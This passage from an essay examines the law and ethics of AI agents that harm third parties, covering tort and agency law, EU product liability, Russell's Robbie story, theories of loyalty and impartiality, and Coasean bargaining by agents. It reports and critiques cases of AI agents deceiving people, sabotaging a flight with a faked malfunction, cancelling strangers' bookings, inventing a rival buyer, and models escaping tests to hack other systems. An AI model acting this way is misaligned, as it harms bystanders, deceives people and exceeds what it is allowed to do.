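| How certain the injury is | She received an eighth instead of everything | The stranger has a hotel bill |
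| How closely the conduct is connected to the injury | A valid will would have given her the estate | The cancellation alone cost the stranger the room |
| How much moral blame the conduct deserves | A lot, since Irving was practicing law illegally | A lot if the user approved the cancellation, less if nobody knew of it |
| Whether liability would prevent future harm | Only she had lost anything, so otherwise Irving would have paid nobody | The user is happy with the room, so only the stranger has a reason to sue |

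The factors don't dictate a result, but the stranger seems to have a good claim against somebody. If the user ordered the cancellation, the stranger could also bring a simpler claim for deliberate interference with a contract.

The couple who missed the last restaurant table would almost certainly lose a lawsuit. Booking an available table isn't careless, and Gibson noted that courts refuse such claims when nobody could have foreseen harm to the particular person who sues. In 2019, the same court rejected claims by businesses near Los Angeles that had lost income because of a huge gas leak, partly because it saw no clear way to limit who could sue.

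The Supreme Court of California extended the *Biakanja* rule to lawyers in *Lucas v. Hamm* (1961), but it didn't hold the lawyer in that case liable, because he had misapplied a rule that even careful lawyers get wrong. In *Heyer v. Flaig* (1969), the court confirmed that a lawyer who drafts a will owes a duty directly to the intended heir. This duty doesn't divide the lawyer's loyalty, because the client and the heir want the same thing. The hotel user and the stranger, however, are competing for a room, and courts are much more reluctant to make anyone responsible for the interests of a client's rival.

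### Loyal to one person, answerable to others

Agency law deals with this conflict by giving the agent different duties to different people. The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not law, but courts often follow it. The Restatement defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning that the agent must act for the principal's benefit.

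Suppose a florist sends her assistant, Sam, to buy a used van for at most 8,000 dollars. If the dealer would accept 7,500, Sam may not pay 8,000 and split the extra 500 with the dealer, because he owes the florist a duty of loyalty. He owes no such duty to the dealer, or to another customer who needs the van more.

But loyalty to the florist doesn't excuse the harm Sam does to others. If he carelessly scrapes another customer's car on the test drive, he is liable for the damage, even though he was working for her. She is probably liable too, because employers answer for wrongs their employees commit on the job.

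Suppose Sam signs a contract for a 10,000-dollar van. If the florist had told the dealer that Sam buys all her vehicles, the dealer could reasonably believe Sam was allowed to buy this one, and she must honor the deal. The Restatement calls this apparent authority. If she had done nothing to create that impression, she owes nothing, but the dealer can sue Sam, because agents implicitly promise that they have the authority they claim.

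Sam also has a reason to name the florist. If he names her and stays within his authority, the contract is between her and the dealer, and he is not a party to it. If he conceals her name, or the fact that he is buying for someone else, the dealer can demand payment from him as well.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) explains why the law protects counterparties in these ways. If principals could keep the profitable deals their agents made and disown the others, outsiders would bear the cost and would soon refuse to deal with agents. This reasoning applies to counterparties, while a bystander has to rely mostly on the rule that made Sam pay for the scraped car.

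### Where loyalty has to stop

An assistant can also owe money to the person the principal is cheating. In *Royal Brunei Airlines v Tan* (1995), a travel agency had agreed to hold the money it collected for tickets in trust for an airline, but spent it on its own business and became insolvent. The Privy Council in London, hearing an appeal from Brunei, held the agency's managing director personally liable because he had dishonestly helped it break the trust. American courts impose similar liability on people who knowingly help someone breach a fiduciary duty. A human bookkeeper who knowingly falsified records for Marcus, the startup founder in the fraud experiment, could therefore owe the company money, and loyalty to Marcus would be no defense.

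The rule is harder to use against an AI agent because it depends on what the helper knew. Courts are unlikely to treat software as knowing anything in the legal sense, and the company that supplies it usually doesn't know what a particular user is doing.

Lawyers owe their clients strong loyalty, but they also have explicit duties to outsiders. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone while representing a client. The lawyer may keep quiet about the lowest price a client would accept, but inventing a rival buyer, as one negotiating agent did, would probably break the rule. Developers could train agents to follow the same rule without making them much less useful.

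The Model Rules also prohibit tactics that have no substantial purpose other than to embarrass, delay or burden a third person. Applied to AI agents, this rule would forbid flooding a business with messages to punish it for a bad review. It wouldn't forbid the hundred requests for kitchen quotes, because each one might still save the user a little money. Lawyers who break these rules risk losing their licenses, a penalty that can't apply to an AI agent because it has no license.

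### What computer science leaves out

Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a law professor, think computer science has neglected third parties. According to *AI Agents and the Law*, the field's standard model of an agent includes only the software and the person who sets its objective. AI companies have mostly trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper proposes that agents also be loyal to their users and disclose whom they represent. A restaurant could then accept a booking from a regular customer's agent and refuse one from a reseller's bot.

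In their 2026 article, Desai and Riedl argue against treating software as an agent in the legal sense. Sam agreed to work for the florist and behaves partly because he might have to pay if he doesn't, whereas software cannot consent and doesn't fear a lawsuit. They also worry that if courts treated AI agents as legal persons, the companies behind them could avoid liability. They would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve.

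Desai and Riedl think online commerce already solves many of these problems. In one example, an agent tries to buy a rare book priced at 24 million dollars, and the user's credit card company declines the payment. Sellers can also shut out agents that cause too many returns. But these checks mainly establish whether a buyer can pay, and a card company would see nothing wrong with the payment for the stranger's hotel room. They suggest that harm to third parties may fall under product liability, the law on defective products.

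More loyal agents could even be worse for outsiders. *AI Agents and the Law* describes loyalty as maximizing the user's benefit above all else, with an exception for illegal actions. An agent trained on that principle alone would send all hundred requests for quotes. Harmlessness training might restrain it, but harmlessness is usually defined as avoiding offensive or dangerous behavior, which doesn't include wasting ten minutes of a painter's time.

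### Who pays when nobody can sue the agent

If Sam were software, the money would have to come from the user, the deployer (the company that offers the agent to users) or the developer that built it. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars.

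The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It may not change many outcomes, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, found no case in which a defendant had won with that argument.

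The stranger whose room the agent canceled must still prove every other part of the claim. The California Chamber of Commerce had feared that the draft would exclude evidence about who was at fault, but the final law expressly allows defendants to present it and to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. So the user can blame the developer, who can in turn blame the hotel's booking software.

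Companies can also use contracts to decide who pays, but only among the parties who sign. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by their AI agents. Such a term can't take away an outsider's claim.

Deployers may find it hard to shift responsibility when the AI speaks for them. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected Google's argument that users can check the information, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. An email that an agent sends in its user's name is less obviously the deployer's own statement.

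A more basic limit of negligence law is that it covers only harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Suppose a company's agents would wrongly cancel 1,000 bookings a year, at a cost of 90 dollars each, and a 30,000-dollar safety check would prevent 900 of these cancellations. The check is worth having because it avoids 81,000 dollars in losses. But if the company installs it and no other precaution is reasonable, the remaining 100 victims get nothing. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, the company would owe them 9,000 dollars in total. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate for these cases if care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

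The dispute became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organizations' systems. Stan (2026) reported in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that nobody could yet say who was liable. Senators from both parties have called for the makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

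### Europe's new rules leave out lost money

The European Union is introducing strict liability for defective software through the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that companies first put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. Software already on the market by that date generally remains under the older rules. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9 to December 8. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the rules into national law.

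Under the directive, any injured person can sue, including a bystander who never used the product. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built it. It can't use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, or reduce what it owes because somebody else, such as the user, also contributed to the harm. If proving a defect is excessively difficult because the technology is complex, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely.

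The directive's main restriction is the kind of loss it covers. It applies to death, injury, property damage, and data loss, but not to money or opportunities lost without any of these harms.

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Cancels a stranger's hotel room | No, the stranger has lost only money |
| Makes a painter price an unnecessary job | No, the painter has lost only time |
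| Deletes a relative's family photos | Yes |
| Deletes a colleague's work folder | No, the directive excludes data used for professional purposes |
| Publishes an attack on a volunteer, who becomes ill | Possibly, if doctors recognize the psychological harm |
| Hides income of which a charity should receive a share | No, it is only money, and a charity is not a natural person |

A person who can prove a loss still has to show that the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It could therefore exclude some agents that hobbyists run at home, though it might cover the commercial AI models behind them.

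National law still applies to the losses that the directive leaves out. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new attempt. Lawmakers are divided, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would excuse as innovative. The new directive already covers harm like that, so further rules would matter more to people like the hotel guest.

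### A right to undo a mistake

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every U.S. state except New York has adopted, allows software to make binding contracts even if no human reviews them. But it also gives counterparties a protection a little like a confirmation prompt. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's "electronic agent" can cancel the result if the software offered no chance to prevent or correct the mistake.

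Suppose a woman is selling a bicycle and a buyer's agent asks for her price. She means to type 65 dollars but types 6.50, and the agent accepts and pays at once. She can cancel if she promptly tells the buyer about the error, takes reasonable steps to return the money and hasn't benefited from it. The buyer can't make her give up this right in advance.

She would lose it if the agent had first asked, "You are offering the bicycle for $6.50. Is that correct?" The Act doesn't require that question, but asking it makes the deal safer for the buyer. A company that designs shopping agents therefore has a reason to let the person on the other side check the terms too.

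The right covers only mistakes by individuals, so it may not help if the seller's own AI agent gets the price wrong. It also does not help a seller who knowingly accepted a low price and later regrets it.

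## The robot that delays someone else's flight: loyalty against impartiality

The law limits what an assistant may do for an employer, but it doesn't settle how partial an assistant ought to be. *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book about keeping AI under human control, explores this with a story about a household robot called Robbie. His owner, Harriet, has agreed to meet the secretary-general at half past seven, but her husband expects her at seven for their twentieth anniversary dinner. Robbie warned her about the clash, but she overruled him. Now she feels she can't tell the secretary-general that she is too busy. Robbie tells her not to worry, because he has arranged for the secretary-general's plane to be delayed by "some kind of computer malfunction". The secretary-general sends her apologies and is happy to have lunch the next day.

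Everybody in the story seems content, and the victim even apologizes for a delay that Robbie caused. Russell uses the story to show what is wrong with a purely loyal machine, one that considers only its owner's preferences. Robbie's design prevents it from delaying a stranger only if Harriet cares about other people and so wouldn't want the delay.

Russell considers making Harriet pay for any harm Robbie does, as dog owners in most American states must when their dog bites a child. He thinks this would only teach Robbie not to get caught. A loyal Robbie would also find many legal ways to help Harriet that leave other people worse off. He would push in at the supermarket checkout, and he would walk past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Lawmakers would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up.

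### Counting everyone equally

The obvious alternative is a robot that gives everyone's interests equal weight, as utilitarians recommend. Some invented figures illustrate how it would choose. Suppose keeping the dinner is worth 600 dollars to Harriet, and the embarrassment of phoning the secretary-general's office to ask for another time would cost her the equivalent of 50 dollars. A two-hour delay would cost the people on a small private plane 500 dollars in total, while the total for 150 people on an airliner would be 6,000 dollars.

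| What Robbie does | Harriet gains (dollars) | Others lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones to ask for lunch tomorrow | 550 | 100 | 450 |
| Delays a private plane | 600 | 500 | 100 |
| Delays an airliner | 600 | 6,000 | −5,400 |

A purely loyal Robbie compares 600 with 550 and delays the plane, even a full airliner, to spare Harriet one awkward call. An impartial Robbie makes the call. But if nobody answers the phone, he delays the private plane, because the total benefit is still positive. So giving everyone's interests equal weight doesn't guarantee that the secretary-general will be safe from sabotage. A more careful utilitarian would add that nobody could trust a timetable if robots did this whenever the benefits outweighed the harms. Russell thinks machines may get better results by following moral rules than by calculating each case.

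Robbie also has to measure Harriet's dinner and a stranger's delay on the same scale. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that nobody can compare feelings across minds. Russell is less pessimistic, suspecting that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that machines could learn about them by observation.

Adding up what people want has an odd effect on kind people. Let h be Harriet's own well-being and s a stranger's. Harriet is selfish, so her utility is just h. The stranger cares half as much about Harriet as about themselves, so their utility is s + 0.5h. Robbie then maximizes

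$$h+(s+0.5h)=1.5h+s$$

and Harriet counts for one and a half times as much as the stranger, because the stranger is nice. Russell admits that this may look grossly unfair, but in his simple model the kind person is at peace with it, as a parent is with a newborn. A volunteer maintainer who is patient with strangers might feel differently on finding that agents therefore send them more work.

Impartiality also creates a problem for Harriet. In another of Russell's scenes, she comes home hungry after a long day and asks for dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it would never help anyone. Russell suggests Robbie will need some extra loyalty to Harriet, perhaps related to what she paid for him.

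With the figures above, that compromise works quite well for the plane. If Robbie multiplies Harriet's gains by a weight w, he prefers delaying the private plane to phoning only if

$$600w-500>550w-100$$

which means w must be more than 8. For the airliner, it must be more than 118. But the economist Robin Hanson, in a review called *Russell’s Human Compatible*, objects that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. The arithmetic supports him. Cutting in front of three shoppers might save Harriet six minutes and cost them two minutes each. Stealing 100 dollars gives her 100 and costs somebody else 100. Since the gain and the loss are equal, any weight above 1 tips the balance, unless Robbie also counts the fear and mistrust that theft creates.

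Hanson still thinks loyal robots are acceptable. He argues that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for cheating and discourage it together, so robot servants would cause no more trouble than clever human ones. That seems plausible for theft and for sabotaged planes, which airlines investigate. It's less comforting for people who have no robot, or who never learn they have lost anything, like the stranger on the gym's waiting list.

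### Costs that nobody may impose

A rights-based Robbie would refuse to steal however much weight he gave to Harriet, because the money isn't hers. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that some ways of affecting people's lives, such as force, theft and fraud, violate their rights and are therefore forbidden. Tampering with an airline's computers without its permission surely belongs on that list, so this Robbie leaves the plane alone whether the total is plus 100 or minus 5,400, though he can still phone.

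Much depends on which rights are on the list. If people had a right against every burden they hadn't agreed to, Robbie couldn't send a polite email, since reading it takes somebody's time. If the list is as short as Nozick's, Robbie may ask a hundred painters for quotes and walk past the person having a heart attack, because neither involves force or fraud. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later placed rights like these in the first of several layers of ethics and thought that a society should enforce only that layer. A decent person does more than it requires, and the company that makes Robbie would have to decide how much more he should do.

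### Lawyers as friends, managers as competitors

Lawyers have argued for decades about how far a professional may favor one person over everyone else. In "The Lawyer as Friend" (1976), the law professor Charles Fried defended lawyers who favor their clients by comparing a lawyer to a "special purpose" friend. Kennedy (2025), in a tribute to Fried, quotes his claim that people are "entitled to reserve a portion of our concern" and give it to whomever they like, as they do in friendship. On this view, Robbie needn't leave for Somalia, just as Harriet needn't give her anniversary dinner to someone hungrier.

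Fried assumed a lawyer who scrupulously obeys the law and the profession's rules, and asked whether that lawyer's life deserves moral respect, so he wasn't defending sabotage. He allowed a lawyer to use an unfair legal rule for a client, but distinguished this from personally wronging someone, for instance by lying to them, as Robbie does by inventing a malfunction.

The comparison with friendship fits a robot badly in one respect. Fried's lawyer has a life of their own and a limited amount of concern to give. Russell points out that humans, unlike machines, have individual rights that can conflict with a supposed duty to serve others. It makes more sense to say that the concern is Harriet's and she expresses it through Robbie. He may then be as partial as she could decently be herself, so he may try to save her dinner, but not by sabotaging the flight.

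The philosopher David Luban answered arguments like Fried's in "The Adversary System Excuse", which appears alongside Fried's article in the collection *The Ethics of Lawyers*. Lawyers often excuse harm to outsiders by saying that the legal system needs each side to have a committed advocate. Luban argued that this excuse is only as good as the system itself. It is strong in criminal defense, because the state is powerful and can abuse its power, but much weaker in a civil dispute, where the other side may be a person with less money.

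In court, though, the other side normally has a chance to be heard, and a judge decides. Nobody represented the secretary-general when Robbie considered the plane. Partiality is easier to defend when the buyer and seller of a used van each have an agent haggling for them than when an agent harms an unrepresented bystander.

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath developed a similar idea for business, notably in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that managers may try to beat their rivals, and needn't love them, because competition tends to give customers better and cheaper goods. This justifies only competition that has that effect, so managers shouldn't profit from market failures, where competition stops working well, even if the law allows it. For example, a firm might be able to pollute for free, or know about a defect that its customers can't see.

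Heath's rule works better than rights in the case of the hundred kitchen quotes. An agent that follows it acts as though its user had to pay Pigou's charge for the painters' time, so it stops at nine quotes. It may still bargain hard over the price, because competition is supposed to lower prices, but it may not invent a rival buyer.

The table compares the four approaches on cases less dramatic than the plane.

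| Case | Loyal to a selfish owner | Impartial | Respects a short list of rights | Partial, but follows Heath's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in at the checkout | Yes | No, since nobody gains overall | Depends on the shop's rules | No |
| Book the last restaurant table | Yes | Only if nobody else wants it more | Yes | Yes |
| Ask for quotes 10 to 100 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Stop for the heart attack | No | Yes | Optional | Yes, since competition is no excuse here |

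Heath's rule gives the most sensible answers here, at least if you think that Harriet may have the table and the painters should be bothered less. But Heath wrote about firms in markets, and a volunteer's reviewing time isn't for sale, so the rule has to be stretched somewhat to cover it. A company that follows the rule may also lose customers. If its agent asks nine painters for quotes and a rival's asks a hundred, the rival's agent saves its user more money, and many users would choose it. One company's restraint may therefore do little to help the painters.

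### Rejected suitors and the right to a say

All four Robbies decide for themselves what to do about the secretary-general, but perhaps they should ask her. Many democratic theorists accept the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Roman law and credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who applied it to governments. Dahl thought it probably the best general rule for deciding whom to include, but he also saw that it might give people in other countries a say. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should take part in American elections because the results affected them so much.

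The political theorist Robert Goodin accepts something close to that, and Robbie's case shows why. Cancelling the dinner affects Harriet's husband, delaying the plane affects its passengers, and moving the meeting to lunch may affect somebody who had hoped for that hour. So Robbie can't know whom to consult until he has decided what to do. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any of the options might affect, which for a big enough decision means the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* finds this the only coherent reading but argues that the principle then can't be used to set the boundaries of an electorate, which was its original purpose. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, thinks that an ideal world would have no limit on who votes but would still have limits on what they vote about.

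Nozick had already given examples of decisions that affect people who have no right to a say in them. Four men propose to a woman. Her choice will deeply affect all four, as well as anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, yet nobody would suggest that she and the four men vote on it. If the conductor Arturo Toscanini had retired, the players in his orchestra would have had to look for other, probably worse jobs, but they had no right to a say in when he retired. People who borrow a bus for a year and come to depend on it also have no say in whether the owner takes it back.

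Applied to agents, this means that the couple who wanted the last table can't complain that nobody consulted them, but the stranger whom an agent removed from the gym's waiting list can, because the place was already theirs. A café that hired extra staff because somebody's agent ordered lunch there every day is like the bus borrowers, and it can't veto the user's decision to stop ordering when they get tired of the food.

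But the woman's right covers only her own choice. If a dating app decides whose proposals thousands of women will see, no single woman's freedom to choose justifies that decision, and the men it hides have a better case for some influence. An AI company is in a similar position when it decides how millions of agents will handle waiting lists. Fung and Gray report that many theorists now apply the principle to companies and charities as well as governments. It is more convincing for a company's general rules than for one user's booking, though the political philosopher Anna Stilz points out that many legitimate organizations, including churches and universities, don't run themselves by vote.

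Narrower versions of the principle avoid giving everybody a say in everything. One gives a say only to people who must obey the decision. That suits governments, but the secretary-general doesn't have to obey Harriet and so would get no say. The political theorist Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, focuses on people's essential interests in developing themselves and running their own lives. A lost Pilates class wouldn't count, but an agent's published attack on someone's character might. Laura Valentini favors basing a say on contribution. She lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but couldn't vote because she wasn't a citizen. She thinks she deserved some influence because she had helped to sustain the country's shared arrangements, not simply because the result affected her. By that test, matplotlib's maintainers have a strong claim to decide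 how agents may use the project, and companies that only download it have a weaker one.

Influence could also rise with how much a person has at stake. Thomas Christiano observes that unregulated bargaining often gives less influence to those with more at stake. A person who badly needs a job has more at stake than the restaurant chain that might hire them, but less power over the terms. Likewise, a painter who is short of work will answer every request for a quote, even when most are pointless.

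Stilz also doubts that a vote protects people very well, since the majority can outvote them. In the gym example, with the chances assumed earlier, removing the stranger at the head of the four-person list improves the odds of the other three, so the stranger would probably have lost a vote by three to one. A rule that nobody may cancel another member's place would have protected the stranger better.

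### Being counted and being asked

Nozick added that someone with the right to make a decision may still have to consider how it affects others. The woman shouldn't announce her choice in a way that humiliates the three men she rejects, even though they have no say in it. Valentini similarly thinks political decisions should take affected interests into account almost everywhere, without giving every affected person a vote. Fung and Gray say affected people have a passive form of influence when decision makers have to review how their choices will affect others.

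For an agent, counting a person's interests is usually easier than asking. It doesn't interrupt anybody, and it works for people nobody can identify in advance. But Robbie has to guess. He may assume that moving the meeting costs the secretary-general 100 dollars, when she could have told him that she is flying home at dawn and would lose the meeting altogether. Her agreement also matters when his guess is right. If she agrees to lunch, the two of them have rescheduled, but if Robbie grounds her plane because he correctly predicts that she wouldn't mind, he has still deceived her.

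So asking is worthwhile when the person is easy to reach, the loss may be large and the agent knows little about it. All three hold for the secretary-general. The agent already knows roughly how much of a burden a request is for the tenth painter, so asking first would gain little. Counting the loss still needs some outside check, however, because the agent works for somebody who benefits from a low estimate.

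### Rules that the painter could accept too

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), argue that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal". They say that alignment, the effort to make AI behave as people want, involves four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. The usual picture includes only the machine and its user. In their account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favors the user at society's expense, as the loyal Robbie does. It is also misaligned if it unduly limits the user for the sake of a collective goal, which is roughly Harriet's complaint when Robbie leaves for Somalia.

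Gabriel and Keeling see a particular risk that developers will put users ahead of non-users when the harm is spread thinly across many people. They also find the common formula that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless too vague for cases in which helping one person hurts another. An assistant may presumably favor its user to some extent, so strict impartiality isn't required. It also isn't always right to weigh one person's benefit against another's loss, because people have rights, such as privacy, that shouldn't be overridden just because someone else would benefit enough.

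The difficult word is "disproportionately", for which Gabriel and Keeling don't give a number. They want principles that come from a fair public process. This partly continues Gabriel's argument in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to discover the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling describe alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They think that neither following the user's intentions nor being helpful, honest and harmless has the right kind of justification, because the people whom an AI system affects are owed reasons that they could accept. The user's approval doesn't give the painter such a reason.

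One way to find such rules is to ask people to choose them without knowing whom they will benefit. The philosopher John Rawls called this the veil of ignorance, and *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues, tested it in five experiments with about 2,500 people. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know their position in the group were more likely to want the assistant to help the worst-off member first. They also cited fairness as their reason more often, and more of them stood by their choice after learning how it would affect them.

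The same method gives a clear answer about the kitchen quotes. If people didn't know whether they would be the user or one of the painters, and expected to be each about equally often over the years, they would choose a limit of nine requests, because that leaves the most benefit to share. They would also forbid robots to delay planes, since each of them will be a passenger more often than a host with a scheduling conflict. Applying the method doesn't require interrupting any painters, but it does require knowing what a painter's time is worth, which is easiest to learn from painters.

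A process of this kind takes time, and no one is obliged to run it. The best-developed proposals for legislation concern a different relationship, the one between companies and their users. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) want American law to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, starting in fields such as health care and finance. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent and prevent the agent from steering users toward the companies' own products against the users' interests. They could use the data the agent collects only for the user's task unless the user agreed to more. The agent would need the user's consent for certain high-stakes actions.

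The brief deals with a real danger. If Robbie's maker earned a commission from the restaurant, Robbie might save the dinner even when keeping the meeting would be better for Harriet. But the duty of loyalty is owed to the user, who also has the right to consent. Disclosing the commission to Harriet doesn't help the passengers on the plane. The duty wouldn't require Robbie to break the law for her, just as human agents don't have to break it for their principals, but it also gives him no reason to spare the painters.

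Loyalty to users and fairness to outsiders are still compatible, because they restrain different people. The duty of loyalty stops the company from exploiting Harriet, and Heath's rule or a public principle would stop Harriet from exploiting everyone else. Genasci Smith and colleagues also propose a check that would help the people an agent deals with. Before honoring a request, a bank or shop could verify who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorized it to do. With such a check, the secretary-general's office could have trusted a call from Robbie and moved the meeting to lunch without anyone delaying the flight.

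## Proposals to let affected people object, bargain or be paid

Robbie and the secretary-general could settle matters with one phone call, but the fumes from a delivery truck reach everyone on a street. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier proposed giving everyone affected an agent too, so that the agents could bargain with each other. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It starts from Coase's point that bargaining usually costs too much, and argues that AI agents more capable than today's could make it almost free.

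### A fee for driving down the street

Krier's main example is a family whose child has asthma. The family's agent has learned from long conversations how much they mind diesel fumes, and it asks for a payment from each truck that passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that it asks for 3 dollars and twenty other households ask for 10 cents each, so the street's total price is 5 dollars. The truck's agent sees this price while planning its route and compares it with the cost of going around.

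Suppose a truck must pay a street 5 dollars for the harm it does by driving through. If the detour costs 4 dollars, the truck takes it. If the detour costs 7, the truck pays the street, drives through and saves 2. A ban on trucks would waste those 2 dollars. With no rule, the truck would drive through even when the detour costs 4, doing 5 dollars of harm to save 4.

An escrow account could hold the fee until the truck has passed, and a court could make the company pay if it refused. If a neighbor in labor needed the fastest route to the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price to zero or pay to clear the way. Krier would settle some questions by equal votes instead of money, but the essay doesn't clearly separate these from the questions money can settle. It lists a neighborhood's character among the matters for a vote, but also describes a developer buying the residents' consent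 to an ugly building.

Somebody must first decide whether the neighbors have a right to clean air or the truck's operator has a right to pass. Krier would start with existing legal rights and leave changes to democratic politics. The choice determines who gets paid, and it can also affect whether they reach a deal. If the operator has the right to pass and the detour costs 4 dollars, the neighbors must offer more than 4 to keep the truck away. The family will pay at most 3, so the others have to contribute, and each of them would do better to pretend not to mind the fumes. If half of them do, the offer is only 4 dollars, which just covers the detour and gives the operator no reason to accept.

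Making negotiation easier doesn't remove that temptation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) similarly concludes that even if workers' agents could bargain with employers over automation at no cost, firms would still automate too much, because each firm gains by doing so whatever the others do.

Such systems are still a research project. In February 2026, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency published a program thesis by Obadia (2026), who envisions agents that negotiate for people and check that others keep their agreements.

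### One homeowner who wants more

If the developer needs the consent of ten homeowners, any of them can hold out for a very high payment, as at Guidacres. Krier suggests a bargaining club in which each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every owner receives the same amount. Krier argues that exaggerating can't raise an owner's payment and may prevent the deal.

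At least one owner does seem to have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose nine of ten owners would accept 5,000 dollars and the tenth would accept 8,000. The lowest equal payment that satisfies everyone is 8,000. If the tenth owner enters 9,000 instead, all ten get 9,000, as long as the developer is willing to pay 90,000 in total. The tenth owner can only guess how much it is safe to ask for.

Krier's second remedy is a regular fee based on the price each person claims. At 1% a year, an owner who says a house is worth $10 million in order to block a project would owe $100,000 a year. The fee would discourage bluffing, but it would also charge people more when their losses really are large. The family with the asthmatic child would pay 30 times as much as a neighbor, even if both reported their losses truthfully. An exemption for medical needs would fix that, but someone would have to verify the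 medical claims.

Under a third rule, owners who block a project must compensate anyone who loses out as a result, such as tenants whose rents stay high. Owners will then block a project only if they care enough to pay.

### Poorer people and weaker agents

A family that is short of cash may accept 50 cents for fumes that a rich family wouldn't tolerate for 20 dollars, so trucks would tend to drive through poorer streets. Krier acknowledges the problem with the example of a farmer who needs money now and sells pollution rights cheaply. The proposed answer is for thousands of residents' agents to join together and name one price. This should help against a factory that can't easily move, but less against trucks, which can usually switch to another poor street.

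Krier would also give poorer people "agent vouchers", and expects good agents to become as widely available as good phones. Until then, the quality of a person's agent matters, as it did in Anthropic's office market. A weak agent may even accept a deal that loses money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had AI models negotiate supply contracts with each other 9,840 times. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost one side money in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest group never did.

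A voucher for a weak agent could therefore be worse than no voucher. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects any loss-making contract. This check is fairly easy for a company that knows its costs, but a family may not know how much money would make up for a truck's fumes.

### People nobody can find

Krier also imagines a billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party, and whose agent must make an offer to every person who would lose access. These people are harder to identify than the residents of a street, who have addresses, because many of them won't decide to go to the beach until that morning. If the agent pays anyone who claims to have been planning a visit, many people who never go to the beach will file claims, some of them under several names.

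The town could charge the billionaire a fee and spend it on the beach, which would help most visitors without the town having to identify them. The couple who missed the last restaurant table are in the same position as the beachgoers. Giving the couple an agent would help only if they knew early enough that they wanted to eat there.

Krier would limit what people can bargain over. The state would still ban crimes and catastrophic dangers, such as engineered pandemics, because no payment could make up for them.

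### Why free bargaining can still fail

The truck example assumed that the street's residents ask for exactly enough to cover the harm from the fumes. But they would like to get more, and the truck's owner would like to pay less. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that these competing aims can prevent deals that would benefit both sides, even if bargaining itself costs nothing.

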